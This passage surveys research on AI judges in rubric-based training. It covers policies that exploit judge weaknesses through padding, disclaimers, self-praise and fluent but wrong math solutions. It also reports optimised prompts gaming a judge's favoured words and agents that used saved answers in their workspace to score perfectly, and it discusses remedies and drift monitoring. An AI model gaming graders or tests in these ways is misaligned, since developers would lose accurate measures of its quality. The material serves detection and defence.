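The grading prompt told every judge to accept a criterion only if the response met all its parts, yet in 32.9% of all cases the judge accepted one when the response met only one of two or more joint requirements. Splitting compound criteria would be a more direct remedy than this instruction, because it would expose the unmet requirements.

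### When a correctly applied rubric favours worse answers

The second fault showed up in the medical run with the strong judge. The panel of three models compared answers to 500 prompts from the trained model and the base model (the same model before training). The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the base model's on 78.4% when it didn't.

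The panel also rated the answers on a scale from 1 to 7 without using the rubrics:

| Quality | Base model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to what the rubrics reward. They used a model to sort 12,956 criteria by what the judge must check. Criteria for things to include, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of presentation, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria for things to avoid, such as false statements or invented details, carried 8.6%, and the remaining 1.1% fitted neither group.

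After training, the answers met 42.5% of the criteria in the first group, up from 27.6%, and 49.6% of the criteria on things to avoid, down from 51.6%. Safety disclaimers increased most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. Average answer length grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

All the weights in these rubrics are positive, so an extra paragraph may meet another criterion and rarely loses points. Across checkpoints for the same prompt, answers that met more of the criteria for including content tended to be longer and to contain more false claims. But the *share* of claims that were false was almost unrelated to the number of these criteria met, so the extra errors seem to come mainly from making more claims. These are correlations, and Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether different weights would change the outcome.

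Even the judges without rubrics were given some criteria. Their prompt told them to mark down padding, count false claims, and score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. Those instructions target the trained model's weaknesses, so the 78.4% may overstate how often readers would prefer the base model. No human made these comparisons, and a patient might value the extra completeness more than the panel did.

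The conflict was milder on HealthBench questions. Excluding ties, judges with the physicians' rubrics preferred the trained model on 68% of 718 prompts, while judges without them preferred the base model on 57%. The average overall rating fell by only 0.24 points, but the trained model's HealthBench score rose by about 10 points in the same run. HealthBench also puts 76.1% of its weight on things to include, so a higher score does not guarantee better answers overall. This weakens some of the evidence in earlier sections, where HealthBench was often the final test.

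All of these results come from one training run per setting, because more runs would have cost too much. The confidence intervals account for the choice of test prompts but not for variation between training runs.

### Planting a known weakness in the judge

In an ordinary training run, nobody knows which weaknesses the judge has or when the policy starts to exploit them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by adding a weakness themselves. Their environment, CHERRL, uses two judges. One scores the response by the rubric, and the other checks for a single irrelevant feature and adds a bonus if it is there:

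$$\text{training score}=\text{rubric score}+0.5\,b$$

Here $b$ is 1 if the response has the feature and 0 otherwise. The policy receives only the total, but the researchers can track both parts separately. They tried four features: certain words, a particular format, phrases that bless the user, and praise for the response itself. They tested each on instruction following and on medical questions, with Qwen3-4B as the policy.

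The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight settings. It did not learn to bless the user in instruction following or to use the special format in medical answers, possibly because such responses were too rare for training to reinforce.

Wang and colleagues date the start of exploitation to the first step at which the total has diverged from the rubric score and the feature has become common in high-scoring responses. They compare this step with an odds ratio from the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good responses than in poor ones.

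| Task | Feature with a bonus | Odds ratio | Exploitation starts at step | Benchmark score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |
| Medicine | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| Medicine | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| Medicine | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |

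Policies trained without any bonus scored 33.3 on the instruction benchmark and 47.4 on the medical one. Every exploited bonus therefore reduced the policy's gains from training. Self-praise took the longest to emerge but reduced those gains the most.

The policy generally found a feature sooner when it already accompanied good answers. Training then reinforces the feature along with the good answer, even before the bonus has much effect. There were only six runs, but the order in which the policy found the features was much the same with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0. The first weakness a policy exploits may therefore look like part of a real improvement. Disclaimers in medical answers could be an example, because careful answers often contain them.

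Once exploitation begins, a feature seems to spread faster if the policy can produce it easily. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B used the required words every time but produced the special format in only 66% of attempts. The format was also the only feature that spread slowly.

Wang and colleagues then built an agent that searches training logs for exploitation without access to the separate scores. It compares early and late responses, guesses what the policy may be exploiting, counts how often that feature appears and narrows down when it became common. The agent found exploitation in all six runs, and its estimate of the starting step was off by 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors that read responses one step at a time missed three of the six. Since all six runs contained exploitation, this comparison does not measure how often the agent raises false alarms.

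### A better judge, or a judge that is far ahead of the policy

How easily a judge can be exploited may depend on how much stronger it is than the policy, or mainly on the judge's own accuracy. In the first case, developers must upgrade the judge whenever they train a stronger policy. In the second, an accurate judge could be used for many policies.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) compared these explanations on school mathematics. Policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters wrote solutions, and a judge without a reference answer marked each one correct or incorrect. Wang tested 12 combinations of policy and judge. The table covers the smaller policy with five of the judges.

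| Judge | Accuracy in ranking solutions (AUC) | Fooled fraction | Solutions accepted, start to step 150 | Solutions actually correct, start to step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 0.98 | 68% to 100% | 33% to 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 0.82 | 57% to 91% | 33% to 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 0.37 | 47% to 58% | 33% to 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 0.67 | 60% to 88% | 33% to 30% |
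| OLMo 2 7B | 0.829 | 0.85 | 59% to 94% | 33% to 21% |

AUC, measured before training, is the probability that the judge scores a correct solution above a wrong one. The judge stays fixed during training, but the solutions it reads change, and it may accept a larger share of the wrong ones. The fooled fraction measures this increase, averaged over steps 101 to 150. It is 0 if the share is no larger than at the start, and 1 if the judge accepts every wrong solution.

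Within each model family, the larger judge was fooled less often. But size alone predicted this poorly across families, since the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters had fooled fractions from 0.37 to 0.85.

Wang tested the two explanations directly by comparing the smaller policy under the 3B Qwen judge with the larger policy under the 7B Qwen judge. The 3B judge had the bigger lead over its policy, so if the lead explanation were right, that policy should have taken at least as long to fool it. Instead, the smaller policy reached a fooled fraction of 0.5 about 3.5 times sooner. A second planned comparison also counted against the lead explanation.

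This favours the judge's own accuracy as the explanation, but the evidence is not conclusive. Across the 12 combinations, the fooled fraction had a rank correlation of −0.69 with AUC and −0.30 with the judge's lead, and the difference between these correlations could be due to chance. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well as the policy did, so the study provides little evidence about policies that are clearly more capable than their judges.

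The policy's accuracy improved by no more than 4 percentage points on average in any of the 12 combinations. The larger policy gained 5.4 points when its rewards were based on the correct answers, so the judges were the reason it failed to improve under them. The smaller policy made no clear gain even with correct rewards. The solutions that tricked the judges were fluent but contained ordinary mistakes. In one example, the 7B judge accepted a solution that got every step right until it added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

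### The same problem without training

Developers can also optimise a system without changing the model, by having another model rewrite its prompt and keeping the version that scores best. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of doing this in production, mainly for contract review and compliance checks.

In one case, the rewritten prompt made the system use words the judge favoured in its explanations. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system was no better at finding defects. It gained false credit as a trained policy can, but after only a few rounds of prompt editing instead of hundreds of training steps.

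Other failures came from faults in the test setup rather than from the judge's assessments. Agents found saved answers in their workspace and scored 100% on a test where they otherwise scored 68.1%. A software error reversed some expert labels, and the optimiser then deleted correct tax rules from the prompt because following them had lowered the score. In another case, a damaged grading prompt produced no ratings, so the software filled in a default value, which happened to be closer to the human ratings than the original judge's ratings had been.

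Wahi addresses this with fixed checks in code that no model's approval can override. Some tests also include a case that a system can pass only by cheating, so a perfect score reveals cheating. Over about 50 rounds, the checks blocked or reversed 13 changes. In six of these, a model had approved the new prompt but the pass rate then fell, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%.

These examples show what can go wrong, but they don't establish how often it does. They come from one author's systems and one model family, most of the test suites had fewer than 20 cases, and the underlying data is not public.

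### Remedies: stronger judges and earlier stopping

Using a stronger judge is the best-supported remedy. In the medical runs of Mahmoud and colleagues, it raised the best HealthBench score from 29.3 to 31.9 and prevented most of the later decline. In a comparison covering all four runs, the overall rating from judges working without a rubric also fell less with the stronger judge, by 0.95 points instead of 2.26 in medicine and by 0.31 instead of 1.65 in science.

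But those ratings still fell, and even in the strong science run, judges without a rubric preferred the trained model on only 37.6% of prompts. Greater accuracy on a fixed test also doesn't guarantee that a judge is safe to train against. Wang cites work in which more accurate mathematics judges could still be exploited, especially after fine-tuning.

Stopping earlier costs less, but it only works if the developer can tell when quality has peaked. The training score doesn't show this because it peaks at or near the end of the run. Instead, a stronger judge can grade a few hundred responses at intervals, even when it would be too expensive to use for every training response. In the weak medical run, stopping at step 200 would have kept 1.5 HealthBench points that the policy later lost.

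Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a signal that needs no judge, the self-internalization gap. The policy writes ten responses to each prompt with the rubric in its instructions. The researchers then calculate how probable the policy finds those responses with the rubric in view and without it:

$$\Delta=\text{average}\,\big(\ell_{\text{without}}-\ell_{\text{with}}\big)$$

Here $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. Suppose it is −0.6 with the rubric and −0.9 without, so the gap is −0.3. As the policy learns to meet the rubric's criteria without being shown them, the gap moves towards zero. When the gap stops moving or reverses, training has probably stopped helping.

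In all four runs, the gap peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. In the weak medical runs at three model sizes, stopping at the gap's peak would have left the panel's score at most 0.13 points out of 100 below its best, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points for stopping at the training score's peak. The gap and the panel's score also had correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, but this is weaker evidence, because any two quantities that rise together for most of a run will correlate strongly.

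The gap measures how well the policy has learned the rubric, not how good the rubric is. In the strong medical run, the gap kept improving to the end, even though judges without the rubric preferred the base model by then. Using the gap to decide when to stop training therefore limits the damage from false credit but doesn't reveal missing criteria.

### Dropping criteria at random

Yang and colleagues tried to make a fixed rubric harder to exploit by hiding part of it. At each training step, their method removes about 30% or 50% of the rubric's criteria at random and scores responses on the rest. It uses the same reduced rubric for all responses to the same prompt, which keeps the comparison between them fair. Testing always uses the full rubric.

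The idea is that a response should not profit reliably from a single trick. Suppose two replies are each 5 points ahead of the average for their prompt, one because of a single criterion worth 5 and the other because of five criteria worth 1 each. If every criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both keep an average lead of 2.5 points. But the first reply's lead is either 5 or 0, with a standard deviation of 2.5, while the second's varies by only about 1.1. In general, the variance is

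$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2,$$

where $f$ is the share of criteria dropped and $\delta_k$ is how far the response's verdict on criterion $k$ differs from the average for that prompt. Dropout thus makes the reward for a single trick noisier without lowering it relative to other rewards. Yang and colleagues present this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

The table shows Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores on the test questions. The later columns are averages over steps 400 to 600.

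| Field and policy size | Peak, no dropout | Later, no dropout | Later, 30% dropped | Later, 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 8B | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Medicine, 4B | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Medicine, 1.7B | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Science, 8B | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Science, 4B | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Science, 1.7B | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

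Dropout slowed the decline in most settings but did not stop it. In every row, the peak without dropout is higher than either later score with dropout, so a developer who can stop training at the right time gains more from that than from dropout. The peaks are slightly inflated because each is the best of many checks on the test itself, but in science the difference is far too large for that to explain.

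The medical gains are doubtful. Yang and colleagues repeated only one dropout setting, the 4B medical run with 50% dropped. The repeat scored 23.1, compared with 23.2 without dropout, so the apparent gain of 3.0 points disappeared. The 8B model's scores ranged from 27.7 to 30.1 across dropout rates from 20% to 60%, but with that much variation between runs, these differences may mean little.

A refinement drops similar criteria together. If two criteria reward the same thing and each has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, both disappear only 25% of the time, and a trick that satisfies them still earns reward the rest of the time. Dropping them as a block removes both half the time. This scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in all six settings. The 2.8-point gain comes from a comparison with the poor repeat run of ordinary dropout, and it shrinks to about 0.9 points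 when averaged over both runs of each method.

Giving more weight to criteria on which responses differ did not help. Yang and colleagues tested a version of POW3R, which does this, and it scored 27.0 in the 8B medical setting, compared with 28.2 for the unchanged rubric, again in a single run. This is a reason for caution about methods that reward a rubric mainly for separating responses, since a criterion that the policy is learning to exploit may separate them very well.

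### Penalties and updated rubrics

Stronger judges, early stopping and dropout leave the rubric's content unchanged. If the rubric ignores false statements and padding, the obvious remedy is to add penalties for them. Mahmoud and colleagues suggested this but did not test it.

Whether a penalty works depends on how often the judge detects the fault. Suppose an extra sentence has a 20% chance of meeting a criterion worth 2 points and a 30% chance of containing a false claim. Without a penalty, the sentence adds 0.4 points on average. With a 4-point penalty and a judge that detects half of the false claims, it lowers the score by 0.2 points on average, so optimisation favours leaving it out. If the judge detects only one false claim in five, the sentence still adds 0.16 points on average.

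The only direct result on penalties so far is that the HealthBench score fell by 3 points when Li and colleagues added them to the RubricHub rubrics. But HealthBench mostly rewards answers for what they include, so it may undervalue a policy that says less and makes fewer mistakes. Penalties are still a reasonable idea, but there is no good evidence for or against them.

Updating the rubric could in principle correct both faults, by rewording criteria that the judge misreads and adding criteria to cover new faults. *PReMISE* found that its repaired rubrics made deliberate attacks less successful, but it did not train a policy on them. Methods that revise rubrics during training, such as OnlineRubrics and EvoRubrics, have raised benchmark scores. Those scores do not show whether the policy received less false credit, or whether people judging without a rubric would prefer its answers. New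 criteria may even make padding worse if they mostly reward including more material.

To test either remedy fairly, researchers would train the same policy several times with it and several times without it, using a strong judge in every run. Experts who had not seen the rubric would then compare the answers without knowing which run produced them, and mark the false claims in each.

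## Monitoring a judge in use and replacing it

A judge can lose its agreement with experts even when nobody trains a policy on it. Suppose a judge has graded a chatbot's replies about blood tests for six months, and the average score falls from 0.80 to 0.72. The chatbot may have got worse, patients may have begun to ask harder questions, or the company that runs the judge model may have updated it. If physicians have changed their view of what a good reply contains, the average may not move, even though the judge now applies an outdated standard.

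### Telling the causes apart

Three checks help distinguish these explanations. The current judge regrades some old replies, physicians relabel those replies without seeing their earlier labels, and physicians also label a sample of new replies.

| What changed | Judge on old replies | Physicians on old replies | Judge and physicians on new replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot got worse | Same scores | Same labels | Agree as often as before, and both score lower |
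| The cases became harder to judge | Same scores | Same labels | Agree less often |
| The provider updated the judge | Different scores | Same labels | May agree more or less often |
| Physicians revised their standards | Same scores | Different labels | Agree less often |

"Same" means the same within the ordinary variation between two gradings. Several causes can occur together. Because raw agreement shifts with the share of good replies, the developer should compare the rates of false credit and false rejection separately. If the judge and the physicians both give lower scores, the questions may be harder for the chatbot. The developer can find out by having the current chatbot answer some of the old questions again.

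### Labelling new cases every week

Netflix uses a judge to check the short messages that explain why it recommends a title. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* describes how people rate about 300 of these messages a week. The sample has a fixed mix of messages that passed at once, passed after revision or never passed. At least three raters label each message, and the majority label serves as the reference.

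Netflix measures how often the judge and each rater agree with the majority, and raises an alert if the judge's agreement rate is more than two standard deviations below the raters' average. If three raters agree with the majority on 96%, 93% and 90% of messages, the average is 93% and the standard deviation is 3 points, so the limit for the judge is 87%. The limit drops when a difficult week makes the raters disagree more, but it also drops if one rater becomes careless. A standard deviation based on three people is also very imprecise.

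The judge stayed within the limit throughout a five-week trial, so the alert and the retuning it would trigger remain untested in live use. Reviewers still found problems by reading the samples, such as comparisons between stand-up specials that shared tags but came from very different cultural contexts, and messages that met every required criterion but read oddly. When such a pattern recurs, Netflix revises the guidelines behind both the raters' instructions and the judge's rubric, so both change together.

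Upgrading the system being graded also changes the answers the judge sees. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained judges to pick the correct one of two answers to a mathematics problem, using answers from older, weaker models. Every judge was less accurate on answers from newer, stronger models, whose mistakes may be harder to spot. Training on the newer answers instead raised every judge's accuracy on them, by up to 7.6 percentage points, so outdated training data was part of the problem. A judge that works from a prompt has no such training data, so its accuracy may change differently.

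### How many labels a check needs

Suppose a judge used to agree with experts on 90% of verdicts, and a developer wants to notice a fall to 85%. The usual convention accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. With two independent samples, one from before and one from after, each needs about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

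labelled items, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two agreement rates. For a fall from 90% to 85%, that is about 680 items in each sample. For a fall to 80%, it is about 200. Two samples of 300, Netflix's weekly number, would reliably reveal a fall from 90% to about 82%. To detect smaller changes, a developer would have to combine several weeks.

If only the judge has changed, the old and new versions can grade the same items, which removes the differences between samples. Suppose only the old version is right on 7% of the items, and only the new version is right on 2%. Agreement again falls by 5 points, but about 280 items are now enough to detect the drop.

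These numbers are for a single test. A developer who ran an independent test at the 5% level every week would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year if nothing changed.

### Regrading fixed items to see whether the judge moved

Li addresses both the repeated testing and the question of whether the product or the judge has changed. The procedure has five steps:

1. Before monitoring starts, the developer sets aside an anchor set, here 200 items with human ratings, and never changes the items or the ratings.
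2. The judge scores all of them. The average gap between its scores and the human ratings becomes the baseline.
3. During use, the current judge regrades one randomly chosen anchor item for every five live items.
4. A sequential test checks whether the gap has moved away from the baseline.
5. A separate monitor looks for falls in the scores of live outputs. To save money, a cheap judge grades every output and the main judge grades about 30% of them.

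Because the items and ratings are fixed, only a change in the judge can move the gap on the anchor items.

The sequential test works like a series of bets. Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the judge has become harsher. Each regraded item multiplies the money by

$$1+\lambda\,(q-g).$$

Here $g$ is the current gap between judge and human, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and $q$ is the baseline. The size of the bet, $\lambda$, may depend only on earlier results. With $q=0.50$, $g=0.40$ and $\lambda=1$, the money grows by 10%. It passes $100 after 49 such results, or 245 live items.

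If the judge has not changed, wins and losses balance on average. A gambler in a fair game has at most a 1% chance of ever turning $1 into $100, however long the game lasts. A developer who raises an alarm only at $100 can therefore check after every result without increasing the risk of a false alarm. Li runs ten of these bets for chatbot replies, one in each direction for five qualities such as helpfulness and correctness, so the total risk is at most 10%. When nothing had changed, an ordinary test at the 5% level, repeated after every anchor result, gave false alarms in 75% of runs, compared with 3% for the betting test.

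When the live monitor raises an alarm, the developer waits for another 300 items before blaming the product. If the anchor test has also raised an alarm by then, the developer concludes that the judge changed. Li tried this on chatbot replies and summaries, with 60 runs for each situation and the change after 300 of 1,200 items.

| What changed | Correct verdicts, chatbot replies | Correct verdicts, summaries | Median delay of the anchor alarm |
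|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58 of 60 | 58 of 60 | |
| The product got worse | 41 of 60 | 56 of 60 | |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 | 498 and 555 items |
| The judge got a stricter prompt | 57 of 60 | 60 of 60 | 370 and 205 items |
| Worse product and stricter prompt | 53 of 60 | 60 of 60 | 370 and 205 items |

In the last row, "the judge changed" counts as correct because a changed judge makes the alarm about the product unreliable. The developer still has to check the product once the judge is fixed.

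The stricter prompt is a harder test than the new model. The new model gave slightly higher scores overall, and the live monitor detects only falls in scores, so that change was unlikely to trigger a false alarm about the product. The 60 runs also use the same 1,498 items and the same two changes of judge, so they are weak evidence of how the method would handle the next provider's update.

Using too few anchor items makes the procedure unreliable. With 50 items and one regrading for every 20 live items, the test detected the new model in only 4 of 60 runs on chatbot replies. With an artificial drop in the judge's scores and a shorter wait of 50 items, the procedure wrongly attributed the drop to the product in 48 of 60 runs. The full version costs about 64% as much as having the main judge grade every output. It is also slow when there are few outputs to grade. An evaluator that grades 50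 reports a week would need ten weeks to get through 498 items. In that case, the developer can regrade the whole anchor set at once on a fixed schedule.

The test tracks only the average gap, so it can miss a judge that becomes harsher on some items and more lenient on others. When Li replaced the model, the average score for correctness on chatbot replies moved by less than 0.01, but the two models gave different scores to 30% of the items. Developers should therefore also count how many anchor verdicts have changed. Li's test also pools all topics, so a change confined to one topic, such as code, is harder to detect.

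### Revising the prompt when agreement falls

When a judge no longer fits the cases, its prompt may need revision. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automates four decisions: when to revise the prompt, which method to use, which human feedback to learn from, and what the new prompt should be.

They tested it on chatbot conversations from online shops, with human ratings from 1 to 5 for behaviour such as bias and toxicity. The system revised the judge's prompt on a fixed schedule, after 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417 conversation turns. For each revision, it learned from the ratings collected since the last revision and compared candidate prompts on the previous batch of ratings.

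One revision method changes only the rubric. GPT-5.4 writes six new rubrics and six variations on the current one. The system then tests all twelve, along with the current rubric, on a small set of rated turns and keeps whichever does best. Another method, SIMBA, adds rules or worked examples taken from earlier verdicts.

Kleinkop and colleagues imitated drift by abruptly changing the mix of human scores after turn 214. They measured error as the average distance between the judge's score and the human one, not as an agreement rate. The table shows each judge's error for one type of change, using the method that ended with the lowest error for that judge. The figure in brackets is the reduction compared with a prompt that the system never revised.

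| Period | GPT-5.4-nano | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the change | 0.37 (58%) | 0.35 (59%) |
| Just after it | 0.61 (7%) | 0.58 (31%) |
| After the next revision | 0.58 (5%) | 0.52 (46%) |
| After the last revision | 0.46 (34%) | 0.47 (51%) |

By the end, GPT-5.4-nano had regained about half of the advantage it had lost, and Gemma 4 about 70%. However, the unrevised prompt is a weak baseline because it instructs the judge to compare several inputs, although the judge sees only one response at a time.

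Some revisions made the judge less accurate. In a test with a different change in the mix of scores, the system rewrote GPT-5.4-nano's rubric after turn 265, and the error was then 1.33, more than twice that of the unrevised prompt. The choice of feedback may explain this. At turn 265, half of the new ratings came from before the change, as did all of the ratings used to compare candidate prompts, so the system was choosing a prompt that suited the old cases. After a sudden change, a developer should test candidates on recent cases and keep some older ones to check that the new prompt still handles them.

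Kleinkop and colleagues also tried revising whenever the average error over recent ratings passed a threshold. The most sensitive setting, 20 ratings and a threshold of 0.4, lowered the rubric method's overall error from 0.53 to 0.47. But 0.4 is below the method's average error, so this setting probably triggered a revision after almost every 20 new ratings. The improvement may come from revising more often rather than from better timing.

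All these results depend on an immediate human rating for every turn, which a deployed system would rarely have. They also come from one benchmark, with only three runs per condition.

### When people change their standards

Expert labels can also become outdated, sometimes within an hour. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues watched nine developers build automatic checks for a language model that picked out well-known people and organisations from tweets. The developers had up to 40 minutes to choose criteria, grade outputs and inspect the resulting checks.

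The developers' criteria changed as they graded, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Some developers added criteria when they met a new kind of bad output. Others reinterpreted the criteria they had. Two of them began by failing any output that contained something other than a proper noun, but later wanted to pass outputs in which most entries were proper nouns. One of these two also gave bad grades to outputs they did not think were bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

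People need criteria to grade outputs, but they discover their criteria by grading. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would always settle the criteria, because new outputs keep raising new questions. Their sessions were too short to test that. The sessions show that people refine a vague standard when they first apply it, which is different from experts abandoning a settled one after a year.

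A follow-up, *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), also found that people added criteria after seeing outputs, especially about formatting and readability. It notes that they may have been reacting to those outputs rather than changing their standards. A developer can test this by applying the revised criteria to outputs from another model. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents Attune, a tool motivated by criteria drift, which derives scoring rules from cases instead of requiring a complete list of criteria at the start.

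Longer-term evidence is less clear. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 scientists to rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Unknown to the scientists, one idea appeared in both rounds. Its average rating rose by 0.44 points out of 10, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.12 to 1.01, so there may have been no general shift. Individual ratings varied much more, so a change of less than about 4.4 points in one scientist's rating could be ordinary inconsistency.

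Between the rounds, the researchers fitted a model-based evaluator to the first ratings and used it to choose new ideas. The new ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the earlier ones. After subtracting each scientist's change on the repeated idea, the gain became a loss of 0.16, with an interval from −0.77 to 0.45. The researchers conclude that the gain was temporary, but the interval is also consistent with a real improvement of almost half a point. The correction adds a lot of noise because it relies on only one repeated idea per person.

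Their practical advice to include some old items in every labelling round is still sound. An expert who changes a label may just be inconsistent, but if several experts independently change the same labels in the same direction, the standard has probably changed. The developer should then have the affected anchor items relabelled and keep the old labels so that earlier results can still be interpreted.

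Rewriting a criterion may not change the judge's verdicts. When Bagaria and colleagues reversed the meaning of criteria, their small judge usually kept its original verdict. So when medical guidance changes, a developer should test the judge with the new rubric on replies that were right under the old guidance but are wrong under the new.

### Replacing a judge

A developer may replace a judge because it has drifted, its provider is retiring it, or a better model is available. The replacement should go through four steps before its scores count.

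1. *Score in parallel.* Both judges grade the same live outputs for a while, but only the old judge's scores count. Suppose they give 1,000 yes-or-no verdicts each and differ on 90. Experts label those 90 and side with the new judge on 60 and the old one on 30. The new judge is then right on 30 more verdicts, a gain of 3 percentage points. The other 910 cannot affect the difference, because the judges are right or wrong together, but experts should still check a random sample of them for shared errors.

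2. *Compare both judges on the anchor set.* The developer checks false credit and false rejection separately, and looks at important topics one by one, since a better average can hide a new weakness. If the provider has already withdrawn the old model, its saved verdicts on the anchor items can take its place. This is a good reason to save them from the start. Someone should then review the results before the switch, as Netflix requires for a revised rubric.

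3. *Record the version.* Every score needs a record of the exact judge model, its settings, the prompt, the rubric and the rule that combines verdicts. The record should also identify the version of the anchor labels used to approve the judge. The old configuration stays available so that the developer can return to it if the new one fails.

4. *Regrade old results.* A chart that joins the old judge's scores to the new judge's would show the replacement as a change in the product. The new judge should therefore regrade the stored outputs behind any comparison that still matters, much as the Red Queen system discards scores that depended on a replaced evaluator. Singh and colleagues found that judges trained on newer models' answers lost little accuracy on older ones, and sometimes gained, so a newer judge can often do this well.

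If regrading everything costs too much, the new judge can regrade a random sample from each earlier period, and the chart should mark where the judge changed. Adding a constant to the old scores is not a safe substitute. In Li's experiment with chatbot replies, the stricter prompt lowered helpfulness scores by 0.152 but raised verbosity scores by 0.025, so no single constant would have made the old and new scores comparable.
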